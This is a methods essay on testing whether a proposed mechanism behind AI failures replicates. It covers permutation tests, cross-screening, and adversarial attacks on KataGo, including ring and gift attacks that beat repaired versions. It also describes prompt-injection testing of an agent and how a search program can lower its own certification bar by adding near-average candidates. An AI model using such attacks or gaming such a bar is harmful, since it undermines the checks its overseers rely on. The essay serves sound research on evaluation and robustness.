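An automated search can also count its own candidates. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built one for stock-trading strategies. A language model proposes a strategy, a program tests it on past prices, and the model uses the feedback to propose another. The score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns. The program accepts a strategy only if its score exceeds

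√V × K(N)

where N is the number of strategies tried so far, V is the variance of their scores, and K(N) is roughly how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be. For 100 strategies, K is about 2.5.

Gençay froze the protocol and ran 53 searches, most of them with about 100 candidates. All 16 searches without the rising bar returned a winning strategy. Of the 37 with it, 36 returned no certified strategy. On later prices that the searches hadn't used, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy included zero, even for the one that was certified. The bar therefore prevented many unsupported claims. But the intervals were wide, and Gençay didn't plant a strategy known to work, so the study can't show how often the bar would reject a real discovery.

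A program can also lower this bar by trying many strategies that score near the average. Each one raises K slightly but reduces the spread of the scores, √V, by more. With 100 strategies already tried, one more average strategy raises K by about 0.1% and lowers √V by about 0.5%. When Gençay added 30 near-average strategies to recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for V limited the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the bar could never go down prevented it.

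Counting candidates has two further weaknesses that a permutation test avoids. First, Gençay's bar estimates only the *average* score of the luckiest worthless strategy. If 100 scores were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the best would exceed the bar about 44% of the time, so Gençay claims no formal error rate. Second, counting treats overlapping candidates as if they were independent. Gençay's candidates overlapped so heavily that about 100 of them amounted to only six to eight independent ones by one measure, which made the bar stricter than it looks. If the team tested 100 candidates, Bonferroni would require 32 hits out of 40. If those candidates behaved like seven independent ones, a permutation test would lower the bar to about 29 and raise the power from 59% to 91%.

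Judging by Gençay's costs, shuffling seems affordable. One search with 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with one language model and $6.80 with another. At those prices, 39 shuffled searches would cost about $70 to $265, and 999 would cost about $1,800 to $6,800. Searches over long transcripts would probably cost more.

### Nested cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, called folds, and hold out each one in turn. The team could divide its 40 pairs into ten folds of four. For each fold, it would run its search on the other 36 pairs and score the chosen marker on the four held out. If the search has settings to tune, the team would choose them with a second round of cross-validation within the 36 pairs, which makes the procedure nested.

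Nested cross-validation scores each pair with a search that never used it, so it can estimate a search's performance well. Austin and Steyerberg cite a comparison with five events per variable in which tenfold cross-validation gave estimates close to the true value. But the ten searches may choose ten different markers, and then the total is weak evidence about any one of them. The scores also aren't independent, because any two searches share most of their pairs, so the team can't compare the total with the binomial distribution. It could get a valid test by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire cross-validation, but this takes ten times as much computation as the simpler permutation test. With a few dozen events, nested cross-validation is useful for comparing automated searches but is a poor way to confirm a mechanism.

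### Combining many random splits

A single split also leaves the result partly to chance. If a fixed marker has 32 hits on the 40 pairs, it will pass, with at least 15 hits, on 88% of random sets of 20 and fail on the other 12%. In *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008), Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call this a "p-value lottery". They propose splitting the data in half many times. Each time, a program selects variables on one half and tests them on the other, multiplying each p-value by the number of variables selected. Variables that it didn't select get a p-value of 1. Researchers can then combine the results for a variable by taking twice the median of its p-values. They can instead search for the most favourable point in the distribution, but they must then multiply the result by about 4.

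The guarantee holds for large samples. It requires that the selection step almost always keep every variable that matters, and that it select fewer than half as many variables as there are observations. According to a later review, *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a clear gap between large and small effects, with few small ones, can replace the first requirement. With 20 discovery pairs, the team's search picks the true mechanism only about three times in four, which is well short of the first requirement.

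Repeated splitting would also have low power here. To pass at 2.5%, a mechanism needs a median p-value of at most 1.25%, or at least 16 hits out of 20 in a typical split. That takes at least 32 hits on the full 40 pairs, two more than Bonferroni requires for 20 candidates, so a mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% would pass at most 59% of the time. People can't use the method at all, because they would have read every pair after a few splits.

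### Splitting each observation

Some statisticians split each observation instead of splitting the dataset. Suppose a detector counts ten particles. For each particle, a researcher tosses a coin to assign it to the first count or the second. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, the two new counts are independent. The researcher can form a hypothesis from the first and test it on the second. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning and show in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (2023) that ordinary sample splitting is a special case. Thinning lets every observation contribute to both stages, so an outlier doesn't fall entirely into one.

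A related method, data fission, adds noise to a measurement to make one part and subtracts noise to make the other. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) shows that the two methods give equivalent results for bell-curve data. For both methods, researchers must know the type of distribution. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that for bell-curve data they must also know the variance.

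Neither gives the team two independent parts, because a pair is either a hit or a miss, and Dharamshi and colleagues show that a single yes-or-no outcome can't be thinned. If both parts carried information about whether the pair was a hit, a first part that pointed towards a hit would make the second more likely to do so too, so they wouldn't be independent.

Fission can also produce dependent parts, as long as researchers know how the second depends on the first. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) describes this version as important when independent parts are impossible. For example, a custodian could give the team all 40 pairs, with the transcripts cut off at the planted instruction, but secretly swap the labels in a random 15% of them. After the team had chosen its marker using these labels, the custodian would reveal the swaps. The test would be whether they fell mainly on pairs where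 the marker had seemed to miss. If the marker were worthless, swaps would be as common among hits as among misses.

This is a valid test even for human readers, and it doesn't require a count. But it doesn't save any data. An 80% mechanism would stand out by about 2.7 standard errors in both the search and the test, the same as with 20 discovery pairs and 20 sealed ones. The readers would also have to work from transcripts with hidden endings and labels that are wrong about one time in seven.

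### Which method to use

The choice depends on who searches and whether new failures are feasible to collect. The last column assumes 20 independent candidates, one of which is a true mechanism with an 80% hit rate.

| Situation | Method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The team wrote down every candidate before reading | Correct for the number of candidates, using all 40 pairs | 84% |
| A program does the whole search and can't see the outcomes | Shuffle the labels and rerun the search, using all 40 pairs | About 84%, or more if candidates overlap |
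| People read the transcripts, and the team can collect 20 new pairs | Read all 40 pairs and test on the new ones | 78% |
| People read the transcripts, and new pairs are out of reach | Split the 40 pairs evenly | 61% |

A team that qualifies for either of the first two methods shouldn't split, unless it also wants to show outsiders a separate replication. For human readers, collecting new pairs is better than splitting if the team has the resources to run the attacks. Splitting is the fallback, worth using only if the set is large enough for both parts.

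The team has to decide before anyone reads a transcript, because reading all 40 pairs rules out both an untainted list and a seal.

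## Does a confirmed mechanism hold for new attacks and new models?

A random split allows an internal replication, which tests whether a mechanism fits other events from the same collection. The discovery and sealed pairs share their testers, prompts, collection rules, scoring script and agent version, so a fault in any of these affects both parts equally. An external replication uses events collected under different conditions.

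A sealed replication set and a separate study can disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) explains that when a sample from one population is split at random, a hypothesis is either true for both halves or false for both. In separate studies, however, a treatment could have an effect in Cleveland and none in Kyoto.

### A worthless mechanism that replicates

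Suppose an agent obeys attacks at random, regardless of how long ago it last restated its task. Testers attack it repeatedly in one long conversation, stop as soon as it obeys, and use the attempt just before each failure as the matching non-event. The failure always comes later than its partner, so the time since the last restatement is longer for the failure unless the agent restated its task between the two attempts. If such a restatement makes that time shorter for the failure in one pair in five, the hit rate is 80%.

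The marker therefore gets the required 15 hits on 20 sealed pairs 80% of the time, instead of 2.1%. (All calculations for this example assume independent pairs.) Sealing more pairs would make a false replication more likely, because the stopping rule produced the pattern in every pair.

The control comparison in the team's freeze would expose this artefact, because the failure would have the greater total length in all 20 pairs. But a control comparison can only catch artefacts that somebody has thought of. If the testers started a new conversation for every attack, the hit rate would fall to 50% even if nobody had guessed the cause.

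### Attackers don't sample at random

A tester who succeeds with a long web page will probably try more long pages. The failures the team collects therefore depend on what the testers try as well as on the agent.

Suppose that long pages account for a quarter of the failures that a wide range of attacks would produce. The mechanism has a hit rate of 90% on these failures and 50% on the rest, which gives 60% overall. If early success with long pages leads the testers to find three quarters of their failures there, the hit rate in the team's set is 80%. A random split preserves this imbalance, so the mechanism passes the sealed test 80% of the time. It would pass only 13% of the time on 20 pairs drawn evenly from all the failures.

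Each hit rate is correct for its own population, but the team has measured only the first. To estimate the second, it would have to list the kinds of attack it cares about, including kinds that seldom work, and draw attacks from that list at random. It should also record every attempt and any earlier success that suggested it.

*Where World Models Break* shows how much the search method matters. The researchers searched 12,016 possible inputs for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block. They ran each search method 64 times, with 64 queries per run. Random search found an input with an error above a fixed threshold in 7 runs, a standard optimiser did so in 26, and their own method, BasinLens, did so in 35. The difference between the last two is not significant at the 5% level. The random runs suggest that roughly one input in 500 exceeds the threshold. The BasinLens runs could not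 have provided that estimate, so the researchers don't use the failures they find to estimate how common failures are.

The researchers reran failures with new random seeds to test whether they recurred, and ran neighbouring inputs, which differed in one setting, to test whether the failures persisted nearby. The largest errors averaged 1.252 around the worst inputs, compared with at most 0.608 around mid-ranked and randomly chosen inputs. The worst inputs were therefore generally part of regions with large errors rather than isolated points.

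The team could do the same by repeating an attack unchanged, then changing the stranger's name or the wording of the page. If the failure recurs in the unchanged attack but disappears when the name changes, it is probably a quirk of that text. A failure that persists through these changes still doesn't confirm the mechanism, which would require editing the run so that only the gap changes.

### Splits that change something

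The team can test more by choosing which events to seal instead of drawing them at random. The table uses invented counts for the 48 pairs, a 2.5% limit on false positives, and a mechanism with a true hit rate of 80%.

| Sealed part | What it tests | Sealed pairs | Pass bar | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five testers | Dependence on one tester's habits | 14 | 12 | 45% |
| The last month | New tricks and software updates | 20 | 15 | 80% |
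| Calendar tasks | Other kinds of task | 12 | 10 | 56% |
| A newer version of the agent | Changes to the model | 18 | 14 | 72% |

Splitting by time loses the least statistical power, because the team can put the cut-off wherever it likes. But several things may change in a month, and the team can't tell from a failed test which one mattered. Splitting by tester works only if the testers didn't share techniques, and two sealed testers are still a sample of only two. A task family may be too small to test at all, as four payment pairs would be. A newer model may also resist more attacks, so each failure takes longer to collect.

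All four splits make a failed test harder to interpret, because the mechanism may have been false from the start or true only for the discovery events. To find out which, the team could seal some pairs from each source. With 28 sealed pairs, for example, 14 could come from the discovery testers and 14 from other testers. But a mechanism with an 80% hit rate everywhere would pass each test 45% of the time and both only 20% of the time. Comparing the two scores wouldn't help much either. With 12 hits out of 14 in one group and 7 out of 14 in the other, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 10%, so the team couldn't conclude that the mechanism works better for one group.

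*Bias at the Borderline*, the peer-review study whose researchers called their division an internal replication device, also split its papers by time. It tests whether the machine-learning conference ICLR favours prestigious institutions among papers with reviewer scores near the acceptance threshold. Among 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower at equal scores, depending on the part of the data. The researchers registered the test in advance for the 2026 papers and found the gap again.

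The later year is a cleaner test, but its data still comes from the same conference and would repeat an error in how the researchers classified institutions. It also can't yet test the study's citation findings, because the researchers count citations over three years.

### Two teams that test each other's ideas

In *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study*, Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) split the data non-randomly and use both parts for discovery and testing, a method they call two-team cross-screening. The researchers agree on the split and the main outcomes, then divide into two teams. Each team explores one part and writes a plan for testing the other. Each plan gets half of the permitted false-positive rate, and a finding counts as replicable only if it passes under both plans.

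Researchers studied how carrying an unwanted pregnancy to term affects women later in life, using a survey that had followed Wisconsin high-school graduates since 1957. Team A explored 325 matched pairs of Catholic women, and Team B explored 383 pairs of non-Catholic women. The researchers chose this split because some Catholic women may have had unwanted pregnancies after following the Church's teaching on contraception, while non-Catholic women's unwanted pregnancies were more likely to have had other causes. A single source of bias would therefore be unlikely to explain the same result in both groups.

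Roy and colleagues illustrate the principle with a hypothetical finding that people in New York who eat fish live longer. Repeating the study in Philadelphia would add little evidence, because fish is expensive in both cities and its buyers tend to be richer. A study of fishermen's wives in Norway, who ate the fish their husbands couldn't sell, would be a better check because wealth is a less likely explanation there.

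Team A's plan yielded four significant effects among the non-Catholic women. Those with an unwanted pregnancy had more depression, lower self-acceptance, more divorces or separations, and more children from later unwanted pregnancies. Team B's plan failed at its first test among the Catholic women, so the study had no replicable finding.

That result partly reflects the order of Team B's tests. Its plan started with a short subscale on positive feelings, which had shown the largest difference among the non-Catholic women, and stopped at the first failure. The overall depression score was fourth, so testing stopped before reaching it. Team A had found a difference in that score while exploring the Catholic data, with a p-value of 0.017. That is below Team B's threshold of 0.025, so the difference might have replicated if depression had come first, although Team B planned to use a somewhat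 different test.

The method needs two teams because a single team would carry what it learned from the first half into the second. *Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Giving Births* (2022), an earlier plan for the study, treats the tests as valid because the two groups of women are independent of each other and so are the two teams.

For 48 matched pairs, cross-screening compares well with an ordinary split. Suppose each team reads 24 pairs and proposes one mechanism, which is confirmed if it gets at least 18 hits on the other 24. Under the earlier assumptions of 20 candidates and one true mechanism with an 80% hit rate, at least one team finds and confirms the true mechanism 76% of the time, compared with 73% for the best single split. Both teams succeed 59% of the time, which gives a replication in each direction. However, cross-screening needs twice as many readers,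 who mustn't discuss the transcripts, and it leaves no pairs in reserve.

### How attackers found KataGo's weakness

Researchers have tested whether one explanation for an AI system's failures holds for new attackers, new programs and repeated attempts at repair. The system is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

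Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The new program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first weakness they found depended on the scoring rules. The attacking program secured one corner, left some stray stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that the researchers used, the stray stones prevented KataGo's territory from counting. The attacking program won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, meaning that it chose moves without simulating what would follow. Any random split of these games would have confirmed the attack. But as CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) explains, human players would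 have agreed that KataGo had won. (CHAI is an AI safety research centre.)

After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacking program lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers concluded that KataGo misjudges whether ring-shaped groups are safe.

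| Attacker | Opponent | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking program | KataGo without search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Attacking program | KataGo, 4,096 simulations per move | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| Attacking program | KataGo, 10 million simulations per move | 36 of 50 |
| Attacking program, not retrained | Leela Zero | 6.1% |
| Attacking program, not retrained | ELF OpenGo | 3.5% |
| Kellin Pelrine | JBXKata005, a KataGo bot | 14 of 15 |
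| Kellin Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 simulations per move | 6 of 9 |

At 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly, and a novice on the research team beat it in both of their games. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Results against ordinary opponents therefore measure something different from results against a trained attacker.

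### Did the explanation transfer?

More than 2,000 games leave little doubt that this attack beats KataGo. They can't show that other programs have the same weakness, because the sample size for that question is the number of programs tested.

The attacking program won only a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it was often wrong about theirs. Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied its games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against what was then the strongest bot on a public Go server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot still had enough points to win. He also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

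These results are better evidence for the explanation than the program's own wins, because Pelrine won without the program's network or search, just by knowing what kind of position to create. The samples are small, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are wide: 68% to 99.8% for 14 wins out of 15, and 30% to 93% for 6 out of 9. Pelrine also belonged to the team that proposed the explanation. However, Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

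Two news reports from 2026 add little evidence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat top programs with messy, apparently foolish play that weak programs discovered first. That sounds like the same kind of attack, but he gave no count of games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. It attributes his decisive win to calm, territorial play and doesn't mention rings, so the match isn't evidence about this mechanism.

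### New attackers against repaired versions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacking program won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 32 simulations per move, and 119 of 2,050 when the network used no search. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists a similar result of 118 wins in 2,000 games.

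Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacking program against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The search settings differ from those in the earlier test, but more search usually makes KataGo harder to beat, so the difference can't explain the attacker's recovery. The 50 games without a loss had ruled out a failure rate above about 6% against the old attacker, but they provided almost no evidence about how the networks would do against the retrained one.

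*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first continued to add positions from known attacks to KataGo's training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table also includes the 27% result from *Beyond the Board*.

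| Defended version | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
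| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, since attackers needed more training and some failed against deeper search. But new versions of the ring attack beat all three defences, so the original explanation still held even though the original attacker no longer worked. If researchers had tested only that attacker, they would have concluded that the weakness was gone.

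Ring-shaped groups don't account for every failure. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. Rings may also look more dominant than they are, because Tseng and colleagues started most of their attackers from one that already used rings. Of the two they started from an earlier version that didn't, one found the gift attack and the other found a new version of the ring attack. Two searches are far too few to estimate what share of KataGo's weaknesses involve rings.

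### Which part of a mechanism should transfer?

The vision transformer also tested Wu's proposed deeper explanation, that convolutional networks learn to use a group's local shape to judge whether it is safe, and that this judgement fails for large groups. The wins against other programs couldn't test this, because the programs with a known design were convolutional too. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer from scratch, and it had the same weakness. Even without retraining, the original attacking program won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 simulations.

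The failure therefore does not require convolution, although the description of the failure still holds. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training, in which a program learns from games against itself, is the cause. All these programs were probably trained this way, so testing the idea would require a strong program trained differently.

A claim about a mechanism should therefore specify which of its features researchers expect to find in a new model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests several, including what a component does, where it is in the network and when it appears during training. He studied attention heads (components that pass information between words) that focus on the preceding word. In Pythia language models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds, this behaviour appeared at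 similar points in training, at around 1,000 steps. The position of the heads varied more. Differences are likely to be larger between less closely related models. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that an intervention that could reverse signs in other language models largely failed to do so in one.

The team with the 48 pairs should therefore predict only that the gap will be longer in a new agent's failures, unless it has a reason to expect the same length in words. To test this, it needs new failures, which Khurdi got by running three held-out models. But if the developers trained the agent on the team's published attacks, those attacks might produce no failures. The team's testers would then have to develop new attacks against that agent before the team could say whether the mechanism still holds.
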